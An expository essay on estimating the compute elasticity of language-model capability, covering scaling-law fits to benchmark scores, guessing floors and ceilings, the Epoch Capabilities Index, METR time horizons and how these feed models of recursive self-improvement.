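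In the same example, the predicted error never falls below about 35 per cent, however much compute the developer uses, because the loss never falls below E. That limit is hard to believe, since E reflects how unpredictable web text is, and this has no obvious bearing on whether a model can answer a science question correctly. The formula is more reliable for describing the models it was fitted to than for forecasting the performance of much larger ones.

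Within that range, it worked well for averages across tasks. Gadre and colleagues trained models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text. Their main test used 17 tasks on which at least one small model had beaten chance by 10 percentage points. Using runs with a twentieth of the compute, they predicted the largest model's average error on these tasks to within 0.05, 0.14 and 2.94 per cent of its true value for the three collections.

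The predictions were much worse for single tasks. For HellaSwag, which asks a model to pick the most plausible continuation of a short description, the predicted error rates were off by 26 to 82 per cent. For the school science questions of ARC-Easy, they were off by 5 to 29 per cent. Even the good result for the average depended on including a fairly large model in the fit. Without the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the smallest of the three prediction errors rose from 0.05 to 10.64 per cent.

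### Scores that follow an S-curve in compute

Many scores rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach 100 per cent. The usual way to describe such a curve is with odds. A model that answers a fraction p of the questions correctly has odds of p/(1 − p), so a score of 75 per cent means odds of 3. The logarithm of the odds is called the log-odds. If it rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, then

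ln(p / (1 − p)) = constant + b × ln C

and the score follows a logistic curve. Differentiating gives dp / d ln C = b × p × (1 − p). Dividing by the score, or by the error rate with its sign reversed, gives

- an elasticity of b(1 − p) for the score,
- an elasticity of −bp for the error rate,
- an elasticity of b for the odds.

The following table uses b = 0.5. Ten times the compute then multiplies the odds by 3.16, whatever the starting point.

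| Starting score | Score after ten times the compute | Elasticity of score | Elasticity of error rate | Elasticity of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.3% | 0.475 | −0.025 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 76.0% | 0.250 | −0.250 | 0.5 |
| 95% | 98.4% | 0.025 | −0.475 | 0.5 |

The weakest of these models nearly triples its score but makes only a tenth fewer errors. The strongest raises its score by 3.5 per cent and makes two thirds fewer errors. Someone could correctly conclude from the scores that compute hardly matters any more for the strong model, or from the error rates on the same curve that it matters 19 times as much as for the weak one. The error rate is probably the better measure for a company that pays for every mistake, and the score for one that can discard wrong answers at no cost.

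### Guessing floors and score ceilings

The logistic formula runs from 0 to 100 per cent, and few benchmarks do. A model that knows nothing still gets about a quarter of four-option questions right. At the other end, some questions are ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct, so even a perfect model would lose points. With a floor g and a ceiling c, the score becomes

p = g + (c − g) × q

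where q is the part that follows the S-curve. Multiplying out, the elasticity of the reported score is (c − g) × b × q × (1 − q) / p.

A guessing floor hides most of the progress of weak models. With b = 0.5, a floor of 25 per cent and no ceiling below 100, a model with q at 5 per cent scores 28.75 per cent. The elasticity of q is 0.475, but that of the score is only 0.062. Switching to odds corrects this only if the analyst removes the floor first. Odds computed from the raw score have an elasticity of 0.087, compared with 0.5 for the odds of q.

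A ceiling on scores similarly brings the elasticity of strong models' error rates closer to zero. If 5 per cent of the answers are marked wrongly, guessing earns nothing and q has reached 99 per cent, the reported error rate is 5.95 per cent and its elasticity is −0.079. Subtracting the 5 points that no model can avoid gives an elasticity of −0.495.

Guessing floors are fairly easy to measure. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained ten very small models and averaged their scores, which gave floors of 29 per cent on ARC-Easy and 53 per cent on PIQA, a two-option test of everyday physical reasoning. They then subtracted the floor from each score and divided the result by the difference between 100 per cent and the floor.

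Ceilings are harder to estimate. When the researchers had the fitting program choose them, it left seven of the twelve benchmarks at 100 per cent. It put PIQA at 90 per cent, HellaSwag at 91 and LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, at 95. The researchers found these three believable but rejected the estimates of 78 per cent for Winogrande and 51 per cent for WebQS, where no model in the fit had come near a perfect score. Estimates of irreducible loss have the same problem.

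### Predicting scores in two steps

To forecast a benchmark score, many researchers first predict the loss on the benchmark's answers and then convert that loss to accuracy. Meta did this for its Llama 3 models in 2024. According to Krajewski and colleagues, Meta's team related training compute to the loss on the correct option of each question, then used an S-curve to convert that loss to accuracy. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, point out that Meta did this for only one benchmark, ARC-Challenge, the harder version of ARC-Easy. They wanted a method that needed less compute and worked on more tasks.

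"Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders" uses a "ladder" of 16 small models to predict the task scores of two larger ones. The small models come in four sizes between 190 million and 1.3 billion parameters, with each size trained on four different amounts of text. The larger models have 7 billion and 13 billion parameters and were trained on 4 trillion and 5 trillion tokens respectively. Training the whole ladder took less than 1 per cent of the compute used to train the two larger models.

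They first fitted the Chinchilla formula to each benchmark's answer loss, measured per byte of text so that the choice of tokenizer would matter less. They then fitted an S-curve to about 1,400 pairs of loss and accuracy, most of them from unfinished training runs. The tasks were multiple-choice, and a model's answer was the option with the lowest loss.

The combined predictions missed by an average of 3.8 percentage points across eight benchmarks for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger. On four benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, the predictions were within 2 points. ARC-Challenge was the worst, with errors of about 17 per cent of the true score, because the first step predicted too high a loss and the second step therefore predicted too low an accuracy. Using the loss on ordinary web text instead cut the error for the 7-billion-parameter model to 1.4 per cent, but made the predictions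 for MMLU and HellaSwag worse.

The two steps imply a particular elasticity. Write the S-curve so that the log-odds of q rise by s for each nat of answer loss that a model removes. (Any other unit of loss works as well, as long as both steps use it.) One unit of ln C removes γ(L − E), where L, E and γ now belong to the answer loss. The elasticity of the odds is therefore

b = s × γ × (L − E)

The value of b shrinks as compute grows, because L − E does. If γ is 0.178, a thousand times more compute divides b by 3.4. The two-step method is therefore incompatible with a straight line in log-odds, which would keep b constant. The two look alike over a short range of compute, but over a long range the two-step method predicts that even the odds will respond less and less to compute.

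An acceptable prediction of a score can also give a poor estimate of its elasticity. Suppose accuracy rises by 20 points between the ladder and the target, and the prediction misses by 4. This may be accurate enough for a developer planning a training run, but the elasticity depends on the rise, and the error is a fifth of that rise.

Researchers still use the method. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) treats the two-step fit as the traditional approach, but warns that the S-curve fitted in the second step is sensitive to the starting values and settings of the fitting program. It proposes a replacement that avoids fitting in two steps and is based on item response theory, the branch of statistics behind many school examinations.

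### Fitting scores directly to compute

Krajewski and colleagues dropped the loss altogether. With Q for accuracy after removing the guessing floor, they fitted

−ln Q = A / C^α

This has the same form as the exact-answer formula, with A / C^α in place of nℓ, so the elasticity of accuracy is α ln(1/Q). Here, though, α comes from scores and already reflects the mix of easy and hard questions.

They trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters on a mixture of web text, code and mathematics. For the main fit they used 20 tokens per parameter. They estimated the constants from runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, then used them to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error over twelve benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K.

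A second fit, with separate terms for parameters and tokens, shows how much the compute exponent varies between benchmarks. The fit has the form of the Chinchilla law without a floor, so each benchmark's compute exponent is αβ/(α+β), where α and β are its parameter and token exponents. The compute exponents range from 0.12 for WebQS to 0.36 for GSM8K. ARC-Easy's is 0.19, close to the 0.178 of the loss refit. At a corrected score of 50 per cent, the elasticity of accuracy is 0.13 on ARC-Easy and 0.25 on GSM8K. Using the loss exponent instead of each benchmark's own would barely change the elasticity on ARC-Easy but would understate it by half on GSM8K.

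They also compared their formula with the two-step method, apparently on a smaller set of benchmarks. The direct formula's predictions were off by 1.5 points on average, and those of the two-step method with an S-curve were off by 4.7. The S-curve had matched the accuracies well within the fitted range, and they attribute its failure beyond that range to errors from the first step growing in the second.

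Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite. Their single-step predictions of accuracy from model size and training tokens were off by more than 30 points on average. One likely reason is that they extrapolated further. Their targets had about 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest model on their ladder, compared with at most 6.7 times in the later study. Their targets had also trained on far more text per parameter. A direct fit may be more accurate for short extrapolations and a two-step fit safer for long ones, but nobody seems to have compared the two on the same models over both ranges.

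The scoring rule also affects the elasticity. Programming benchmarks often let a model try several times and count a success if any attempt works. With k independent attempts, each succeeding with probability q, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − q)^k. For small q, this chance is about kq and has the same elasticity as q. With q at 30 per cent and ten attempts, the chance is 97 per cent and its elasticity is an eighth of q's. A model's benchmark score can therefore appear to have stopped responding to compute while its success rate on single attempts is still rising quickly.

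Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, studied existing models instead of training new ones. In place of the loss, they used latent variables, which are quantities inferred statistically because they can't be observed directly. This approach lets researchers include far more models, including expensive ones, but published models differ in their data and in how developers refined them after the main training run. As *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes, such refinement can change scores substantially with no change in pretraining compute. If the developers with the most compute also refine their models best, the effect of compute estimated across developers will include the effect of better refinement.

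### The dispute over predictability

All of these methods assume that a regular relationship exists. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, explain why multiple-choice scores often lack one. To choose the right option, a model has to rate it above each of the wrong ones. A model that gives the right option a probability of 30 per cent and spreads the rest fairly evenly over three others answers correctly. A larger model that gives the right option 40 per cent but puts 45 per cent on one tempting wrong answer fails, even though its loss on the right answer is lower. Predicting accuracy therefore also requires knowing how the probabilities of the wrong options change, which a scaling law for the loss does not cover.

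Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, plotted score against loss for all 46 tasks for which Gadre's team had collected results. Only 18 tasks, or 39 per cent, improved smoothly and predictably, as the exponential formula requires. On the other 28, scores fell as the loss improved, rose and then fell, scattered widely, showed no trend, or rose sharply after a long flat stretch.

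They also found that small changes in an experiment could change the trend in task scores. On CommonsenseQA, scores went up and down in one team's results but rose steadily in another's, where the questions had a different number of options. The text used to measure loss also mattered. Models trained on two different collections of web text followed the same curve of HellaSwag score against loss when loss was measured on web text, but different curves when it was measured on computer code.

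This last problem is less serious for a compute elasticity than it looks, because neither the compute nor the score depends on which text a researcher uses to measure the loss. If the compute-to-loss and loss-to-score links use the same text, its effect cancels in their product. It does not cancel if someone takes the two links from different studies, which is a common way to get from a published exponent to a claim about capability.

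Do these results contradict those of Krajewski's team? For the most part, the two studies asked different questions:

- Lourie's team looked at scores against loss, and Krajewski's at scores against compute within one training recipe and one data mixture.
- Lourie's team included tasks on which small models were close to guessing. Krajewski's left out any run that had not beaten chance by 5 points when fitting its formula.
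- Lourie's team counted a task as irregular if its scores followed an S-curve, because such curves are hard to extrapolate. Krajewski's chose its formula partly because it can bend into an S.

Both can therefore be right. A randomly chosen task, tested on whatever models are available, will more often than not fail to give a usable curve, but a well-known benchmark will often give a good one if the models already score above chance and differ only in scale. Krajewski and colleagues accept roughly these conditions. They report that extrapolation becomes reliable only above a compute threshold that varies by task. When they trained on web text alone, scores on mathematics and code stayed at chance, so no elasticity could be estimated for those tasks.

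Some disagreement remains about how much weight the good cases deserve. Twelve popular benchmarks are a small sample, and they probably became popular partly because scores on them rise steadily as models improve. The 39 per cent figure is also weak, because noisy scores from small models can look irregular even if the underlying trend is smooth. Neither number is a good estimate of the share of useful tasks on which compute has a stable effect.

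Recent work has narrowed the problem but not settled it. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that loss corresponds to capability when the training data stay the same, even if the model's size, architecture or tokens change. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) predicts accuracy from several losses on different kinds of text and reports low errors on all 14 benchmarks. This suggests that part of the irregularity comes from summarizing what a model has learned with a single average loss.

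*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces fixed formulas with a neural network trained to forecast a model's accuracy from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. On 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 per cent, compared with 3.56 per cent for logistic curves, which supports the view that no single curve suits every task. Such a network is less convenient than a formula for deriving an elasticity because it has no exponent. An analyst would have to change the compute, run the forecast again and measure the difference.

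Tasks on which small models score close to zero are a particular obstacle because there is almost no slope to measure. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) avoids this problem by giving the models varying amounts of help. Accuracy rises smoothly with help, even for models that get nothing right without it. A joint fit to help and scale then predicts the unaided scores of larger models, whereas a fit to unaided scores alone overestimates them.

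### Measures that can keep one elasticity

A raw score cannot keep the same positive elasticity for long, since it would eventually pass 100 per cent. Raw error rates are a poor measure for weak models, because a weak model can double its score and still make nearly as many errors. Among strong models, error rates can have a roughly constant elasticity, but only until mislabelled questions account for much of the remaining error.

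That leaves −ln p and the odds, each corrected for guessing and, if necessary, for a ceiling. Their compute elasticities cannot both be constant. The table compares them under the exact-answer formula with γ = 0.178 and under the logistic formula with b = 0.5.

| Corrected score | Exact-answer formula: elasticity of −ln p | Exact-answer formula: elasticity of odds | Logistic formula: elasticity of −ln p | Logistic formula: elasticity of odds |
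|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.178 | 0.46 | −0.20 | 0.50 |
| 50% | −0.178 | 0.25 | −0.36 | 0.50 |
| 90% | −0.178 | 0.19 | −0.47 | 0.50 |

Under either formula, the measure that is not constant changes by a factor of about 2.4 between scores of 10 and 90 per cent. Benchmarks on which models' scores cover most of that range should be able to show which formula is more accurate. If the scores all fall between, say, 40 and 60 per cent, both formulas will fit.

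At present, the evidence for −ln p is stronger. The runs by Krajewski's team cover about four orders of magnitude of compute, but fewer on the harder benchmarks, where small models scored too close to chance to be included. The team did not test its formula against a straight line in log-odds, so the case for the formula is incomplete. The odds are still a reasonable choice over one or two orders of magnitude of compute, and they are easier to explain.

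Halving −ln p replaces the score p with its square root, which takes a model from 50 to 71 per cent, or from 90 to 95. If the elasticity of −ln p is constant, both steps require the same multiple of compute, about 49 times at an exponent of 0.178. They are equal progress on this measure, even though the first adds 21 points and the second adds 5.

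## From task scores to a capability scale

The last step combines scores on many tests into one measure of capability. This is necessary because each benchmark can distinguish models only within a narrow range of capability. GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a test of research mathematics, while OpenAI's much later o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reading. A scale that covers all four models has to include both easy and hard tests.

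### Placing models and benchmarks on one scale

Ho and colleagues built such a scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They gave every model a capability I, and every benchmark a difficulty δ and a steepness r. They then assumed that a model's score p on a benchmark follows

ln(p / (1 − p)) = r × (I − δ)

This is the logistic curve again, with capability in place of compute. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. The curve is steep when a benchmark's questions are similar in difficulty, because scores then climb from low to high over a narrow range of capability.

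Scores from models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks on a common scale. In an invented example, two benchmarks both have a steepness of 1, and model A scores 90 per cent on the easy one and 20 per cent on the hard one. Its odds are 9 on the easy benchmark and 1/4 on the hard one, so the two differ in difficulty by ln 36, or about 3.6 units. If model B was tested only on the hard benchmark and scored 50 per cent, the formula predicts odds of 36 on the easy one, or a score of 97 per cent.

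Ho and colleagues fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses together to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. The fit does not use training compute or release dates, so any relationship that appears between capability and compute was not built into it.

The results are fairly stable when the benchmarks change. In the main fit, the capability of the best models rises by 0.55 units a year. When Ho and colleagues repeated the fit 100 times with random selections of benchmarks, the median estimate was 0.54, and 95 per cent of the estimates lay between 0.43 and 0.64.

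The spacing of the scale is less secure because it depends on the assumed curve. Two gaps between models that are equal under the S-curve may not be equal under a straight line that stops at 0 and 100 per cent. The straight line explained 87 per cent of the variation in scores and the S-curve explained 86 per cent, so there is little reason to prefer either.

### The compute slope within model families

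To find out how capability responds to compute, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes that a developer had trained with the same algorithms and data. Within such a family, they fitted

I = k × ln C + constant

where the constant stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. The compute slope, k, is the number of index units that a model gains when its training compute rises by a factor of 2.72 (an e-fold increase).

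There was enough data for three model families, all from Meta and each with four models. The slope was 0.18 for LLaMA, 0.20 for LLaMA 2 and 0.12 for LLaMA 3.1, with a mean of 0.168. At the mean slope, ten times the compute adds 0.39 units. For comparison, GPT-5 is 0.56 units above GPT-4.5.

A mean of three slopes from one company is a weak basis for a general number. Ho and colleagues distrust the LLaMA 3.1 estimate, which is much lower than the other two, but found no strong reason to exclude it. They left Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, with a slope of 0.15, out of the main estimate because its smaller models may have learned partly from the outputs of larger ones. This technique, called distillation, leaves some of the compute behind the smaller models uncounted. Including Qwen 2.5 lowers the mean to 0.1625.

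The way Meta divided its compute also affects the slope. Whitfill and colleagues point out that Meta trained the small and large Llama 3.1 models on the same text, so only the number of parameters grew. Under the refitted Chinchilla constants, with 15 trillion tokens (roughly the size of that text), going from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters lowers the reducible loss from 0.205 to 0.076 nats and takes 51 times the compute. A developer who kept parameters and text in balance would need about 260 times the compute for the same improvement. Meta needed a smaller increase because its smallest model had far more text than the ideal ratio, so adding parameters was unusually effective at reducing loss.

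If capability follows loss, the slope of 0.12 would shrink to about 0.08 per e-fold of well-balanced compute. This correction makes LLaMA 3.1 more of an outlier. It also suggests that k may be too high for any family whose small models were trained on abundant text.

### An index without a zero or a unit

An elasticity requires a percentage change in capability, which the index alone does not determine. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the differences I − δ unchanged, and therefore every predicted score. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every steepness also leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues had to fix the scale by convention, so they gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1.

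On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the June 2024 version) has a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Epoch AI publishes these scores in different units as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One original unit therefore equals 23.8 ECI points. The mean slope of 0.168 original units per e-fold of compute becomes 4.0 ECI points per e-fold, or about 9 points for ten times the compute.

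The elasticity of the index itself is k/I, which depends on the arbitrary choice of zero point. The original index is zero for a model whose capability equals WinoGrande's difficulty, so the elasticity there is infinite. For a weaker model the elasticity is negative, even though extra compute improves that model too.

Taking the exponential of the index solves the problem of the zero. Adding a constant to I only multiplies exp(I) by a fixed factor, which leaves percentage changes alone. The arbitrary unit remains, however. In general, one can define capability as

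Y = exp(h × I)

for any positive h, and the elasticity is then h × k. If the index rises in a straight line with ln C, these are also the only definitions, apart from a constant multiplier, under which the elasticity is the same at every scale. The scores do not favour one h over another, because changing h merely rewrites the same predictions in other symbols. The following table applies the slope of 0.168 to four definitions of capability.

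| Capability defined as | Compute elasticity at Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Compute elasticity at GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original index | 0.093 | 0.063 |
| ECI | 0.031 | 0.027 |
| Exponential of the original index | 0.168 | 0.168 |
| Exponential of ECI | 4.0 | 4.0 |

WinoGrande has a steepness of 1 and a difficulty of 0, so exp(I) equals the formula's predicted odds of a correct answer on it. The elasticity of 0.168 in the third row is therefore the elasticity of those odds. For a benchmark three times as steep, the odds have an elasticity of about 0.5, the same value as in the earlier examples with logistic curves.

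The fourth row corresponds to the odds on an imaginary benchmark 24 times as steep as WinoGrande. By this measure, GPT-5 is e^20 (about 485 million) times as capable as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If we instead measure capability by the exponential of the original index, GPT-5 is 2.3 times as capable. Looking at what the two models can do would not tell us which figure to use, so a high elasticity on the ECI scale is not evidence that compute is especially productive.

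### The estimate of 6.5

Cunningham and colleagues use the last of these definitions in their model of recursive self-improvement. With Y = exp(ECI), the elasticity is the number of ECI points gained per e-fold of compute, so their value of 6.5 means a gain of about 15 points for ten times the compute. The family slopes give elasticities of 4.0 and 9.

They attribute the figure to Epoch's work on capability and compute, including the *Rosetta Stone* study, but they also say they obtained it by regressing ECI on the logarithm of compute across models, using Epoch's data. The slope of that regression differs from a slope within families. Models with more compute also tend to be newer and to have better algorithms, so the slope across models includes the effect of better algorithms as well as the effect of compute.

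Ho and colleagues ran a pooled regression of this kind and warned of the same bias. Their slope was 0.22 (95 per cent interval 0.19 to 0.24), or 5.2 ECI points per e-fold, so pooling accounts for about half of the gap between 4.0 and 6.5.

The other half is unexplained. Epoch AI updates the index continually, and the regression may have used a later version that includes more of the recent models. According to Epoch, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released its first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) in September 2024. If training compute grew four- to fivefold a year over the same period, a line through the best models alone would rise by about 9 points per e-fold of compute. A regression across all models could then give a slope between roughly 4 and 9, depending on how many leading and small models it includes.

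Another possible explanation is that the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 is the October 2024 one, not the June one. The October version has a capability of 1.97 on the original scale, so an original unit would be worth 29.4 points and the pooled slope would be exactly 6.5. This match is probably a coincidence, because the June version fits Epoch's published scores for o1 and o3 better. Those scores are 142.7 and 147.1. The models' original capabilities convert to 141.2 and 146.7 with the June version at 130, and to 139.1 and 145.9 with the October version.

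The family slope is the right kind of estimate for an elasticity with algorithms held fixed, so 4.0 is preferable to 6.5 despite the small sample. With 4.0, the research boost per ECI point that Cunningham and colleagues require for self-sustaining acceleration rises from about 15 to 25 per cent.

### Time horizon as a capability scale

The time horizon is a scale with a natural zero and familiar units, so using it removes the need to pick h arbitrarily. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) explains how METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates it from 228 software tasks. The method resembles item response theory, but it ties each task's difficulty to the time a professional engineer needs to complete it, instead of estimating difficulty from the scores alone.

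Measuring horizons in hours instead of minutes divides them all by 60, which leaves the elasticity unchanged. Changing the required success rate also leaves it unchanged, as long as the curve of success against the logarithm of task length is equally steep for every model. The task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time is then the same fraction of its 50 per cent horizon for every model, so both rise by the same percentage.

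To connect the index to this scale, Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60 per cent of the models for which they had both. They tested it on the rest, where it explained 85 per cent of the variation. A similar line based on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, explained 75 per cent. The fitted relationship is

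horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × I − 4.58)

For GPT-4, with a capability of 1.60, it gives 3.8 minutes, close to the estimate of 4 minutes from METR's tasks.

The fit supplies a value of 3.69 for h. One e-fold of compute adds k to the index, and the index multiplies the horizon through the exponential, so

d ln horizon / d ln C = 3.69 × k

With k at 0.168, the elasticity is 0.62. Ten times the compute multiplies the horizon by 4.2, and doubling the horizon takes about three times the compute. The next table converts each slope.

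| Source of the slope | k (original units) | ECI points per e-fold | Elasticity of time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 2.9 | 0.44 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.15 | 3.6 | 0.55 |
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 4.3 | 0.66 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4.8 | 0.74 |
| Mean of the three LLaMA families | 0.168 | 4.0 | 0.62 |
| All models pooled | 0.22 | 5.2 | 0.81 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 0.27 | 6.5 | 1.01 |

Ho and colleagues estimated the factor of 3.69 across models of different generations, while k comes from models of the same generation, a mismatch the table does not show. If developers have trained newer models specifically for long software tasks, those models' horizons will have grown by more than their benchmark scores suggest. A larger model with the same training would not get that extra benefit, so 0.62 would be too high.

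Whitfill and colleagues avoid the problem by relating the time horizon to compute within Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Their results imply an elasticity if one works backwards through the growth-accounting identity. They take the horizon to have doubled every seven months, which is a growth rate of 1.19 a year in logarithms, and find that OpenAI's research compute grew at nearly the same rate. They estimate that better algorithms multiplied effective compute by about 3.5 a year, a growth rate of 1.25. If training compute grew in step with research compute, as they assume, the elasticity is

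1.19 / (1.19 + 1.25) ≈ 0.49

The index gives 0.44 and 0.55 for the same two families, so the two methods agree well. The methods are not fully independent, because Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores. They also measured the Llama models on METR's tasks less carefully than METR usually does. Still, the agreement suggests that 0.62 is roughly right, though perhaps somewhat high.

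OpenAI's growth rates for compute and time horizon also suggest that 6.5 is too high for an elasticity with algorithms held fixed. A value of 6.5 corresponds to a time-horizon elasticity of about 1. Because compute and the horizon grew at nearly the same rate, that elasticity would attribute all of the horizon's growth to compute and none to better algorithms.

### Errors per step

A second derivation of the elasticity starts from the loss and needs no capability index. Treat a task like an answer that must match exactly, so that one mistake in its n steps ruins it. With an error rate of e per step, the chance of success is (1 − e)^n. Setting this to one half gives the longest task that the model completes half the time:

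n = ln 2 / (−ln(1 − e)) ≈ 0.69 / e

An error rate of 1 per cent per step allows 69 steps, and a rate of 0.5 per cent allows 138. The horizon is therefore inversely proportional to the error rate when errors are rare. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* takes this relationship from Sinha and colleagues (2025).

If the error rate per step is proportional to reducible loss, it scales as compute to the power −γ, and the horizon scales as compute to the power γ. The elasticity of the horizon is therefore the compute exponent, 0.154 with the original Chinchilla constants or 0.178 with the refitted ones. Doubling the horizon means halving the error rate, which takes about 90 times the compute with the original constants and 49 times with the refitted ones. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson et al.) gives the figure of about 90. The derivation through the capability index implies that doubling the horizon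 takes only three times the compute.

The two derivations differ by a factor of 3.5 to 4 in the elasticity, which is too much to put down to uncertainty in k. Several assumptions in the step-by-step model could make its answer too low:

- The loss on ordinary text may be a poor guide to mistakes in software tasks. In the direct fits by Krajewski and colleagues, the compute exponent for school mathematics problems was 0.36, twice the exponent for loss.
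- Models can notice and repair their own mistakes. If each mistake does damage only when an independent check with the same error rate also fails, the effective error rate is e², and the elasticity doubles.
- A task that takes a person ten times as long may not contain ten times as many steps at which a model could fail. To raise 0.178 to 0.62 by this route alone, it would have to contain only about twice as many.

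Success rates by task length partly test the assumption of a constant error rate, which implies that the chance of success decays exponentially with length. METR instead fits a logistic curve to the logarithm of length. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares the two curves on mathematical programming problems. They rank the models almost identically and give horizons of the same order of magnitude. The study describes METR's curve as a convenient summary of the data, with no claim about how a model's reasoning breaks down on harder problems. A constant error rate is therefore a reasonable description of how one model's success falls with length. The assumption that links this rate to the loss is the weak point.

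For that reason, 0.15 to 0.18 is better treated as a lower estimate. The 0.62 figure and the 0.49 implied by Whitfill and colleagues rest on results from actual tasks, although some of the horizons are inferred.

A time horizon also suits some purposes better than others. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who use coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs on their own. One checks the agent's work at regular intervals and wants it to be correct each time. The other wants to hand over the longest task the agent can manage at a tolerable error rate. If the error rate per step falls from 1 to 0.5 per cent and the first engineer checks every 20 steps, the share of stretches without a mistake rises from 82 to 90 per cent, while the second engineer's horizon doubles. As compute grows further, the elasticity of the first engineer's success rate approaches zero and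 that of the second engineer's horizon stays constant, although both use the same agent.

### What survives a change of units

Some quantities come out the same for every h. One is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to raise training compute, with algorithms unchanged, to produce a given improvement. For a difference ΔI between two models, it is

exp(ΔI / k)

Stretching the scale multiplies ΔI and k equally, so their ratio stays the same. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 apart in the original units, which gives 0.84/0.168 = 5. In ECI points, they are 20 apart, which gives 20/4.0 = 5. Either way, the gap corresponds to e^5, or about 150, times as much compute. OpenAI did not necessarily use that much more, since better algorithms also contributed to the gap.

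The result is unit-free but imprecise, because k appears in an exponent. For the same gap, the slope of LLaMA 2 gives a factor of 67, and that of LLaMA 3.1 gives 1,100. With 6.5 ECI points per e-fold, the factor is 22. The discrepancy between 4.0 and 6.5 matters because it changes the estimated value of the gap by a factor of nearly seven.

One could go further and define capability as effective compute, the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues describe this as a conventional starting point for measuring algorithmic progress. The compute elasticity of capability is then 1 by definition, since one per cent more training compute is one per cent more effective compute. The empirical question becomes how much one per cent more effective compute increases the length of the tasks a model can complete or the number of questions it answers correctly.

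The product of the elasticities around a feedback loop also doesn't depend on the choice of capability scale. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, effective compute raises capability, and capability raises research effort. Replacing exp(I) with exp(h × I) multiplies the first elasticity by h and divides the second by h, so their product doesn't change. At the model's threshold, the two elasticities are 6.5 and 0.154, or 0.273 and 3.66 in original units, and the product is 1 in both cases. The product is wrong if the two elasticities come from studies that use different scales. For example, multiplying 0.273 by 0.154 gives 0.042, which makes the loop look 24 times weaker than it is.

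*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes the same point about a different model. The model describes AI research with a technology level A and three elasticities with respect to it. A one per cent rise in A raises the research output of each unit of compute by η per cent, shrinks the share of research tasks that only humans can do by μ per cent, and makes further progress harder by β per cent. Nobody can observe A or say what its units are. Measuring technology by A² instead halves all three elasticities but changes no prediction about observable quantities. Data can therefore identify η, μ and β only up to a common scale. The ratios η/β and μ/β do not depend on that scale, and the model's condition for self-sustaining acceleration contains only such ratios and two other parameters that a change of units does not affect.

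Tadepalli also measures capability in a directly meaningful unit, the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform. To estimate how this share grows, he combines METR's time horizons with the distribution of human completion times, and assumes that the share of tasks longer than a given length falls as a power of that length. The elasticity of the share left to humans with respect to training compute is then minus that power times the elasticity of the horizon. If the power were 0.5, for example, a horizon elasticity of 0.62 would give an elasticity of −0.31 for the share left to humans, and ten times the training compute would roughly halve that share. His own elasticities cannot replace these numbers, because compute in his model means the computation used to run AI researchers, not to train them.

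## How the elasticity changes with model scale

A compute elasticity measured on existing models helps predict the capability of larger ones only if it stays roughly constant as compute grows. The superelasticity, a term from economics, is the percentage by which the elasticity changes when compute rises by one per cent. If the superelasticity is zero, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies capability by the same factor. If it is −0.2, a tenfold increase in compute lowers the elasticity by 37 per cent, so each further tenfold increase multiplies capability by a smaller factor.

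Cunningham and colleagues (2026) judge the superelasticity to be close to zero, although they know of no direct estimates. However, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) finds that the slope of test scores with respect to compute is less than half as steep among large models as among small ones.

### Why a constant elasticity looks plausible

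The superelasticity depends on whether the line relating capability to the logarithm of compute is straight or curved. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the line has looked nearly straight on the Epoch Capabilities Index over many orders of magnitude of compute. If capability is the exponential of the index, a straight line means a constant elasticity.

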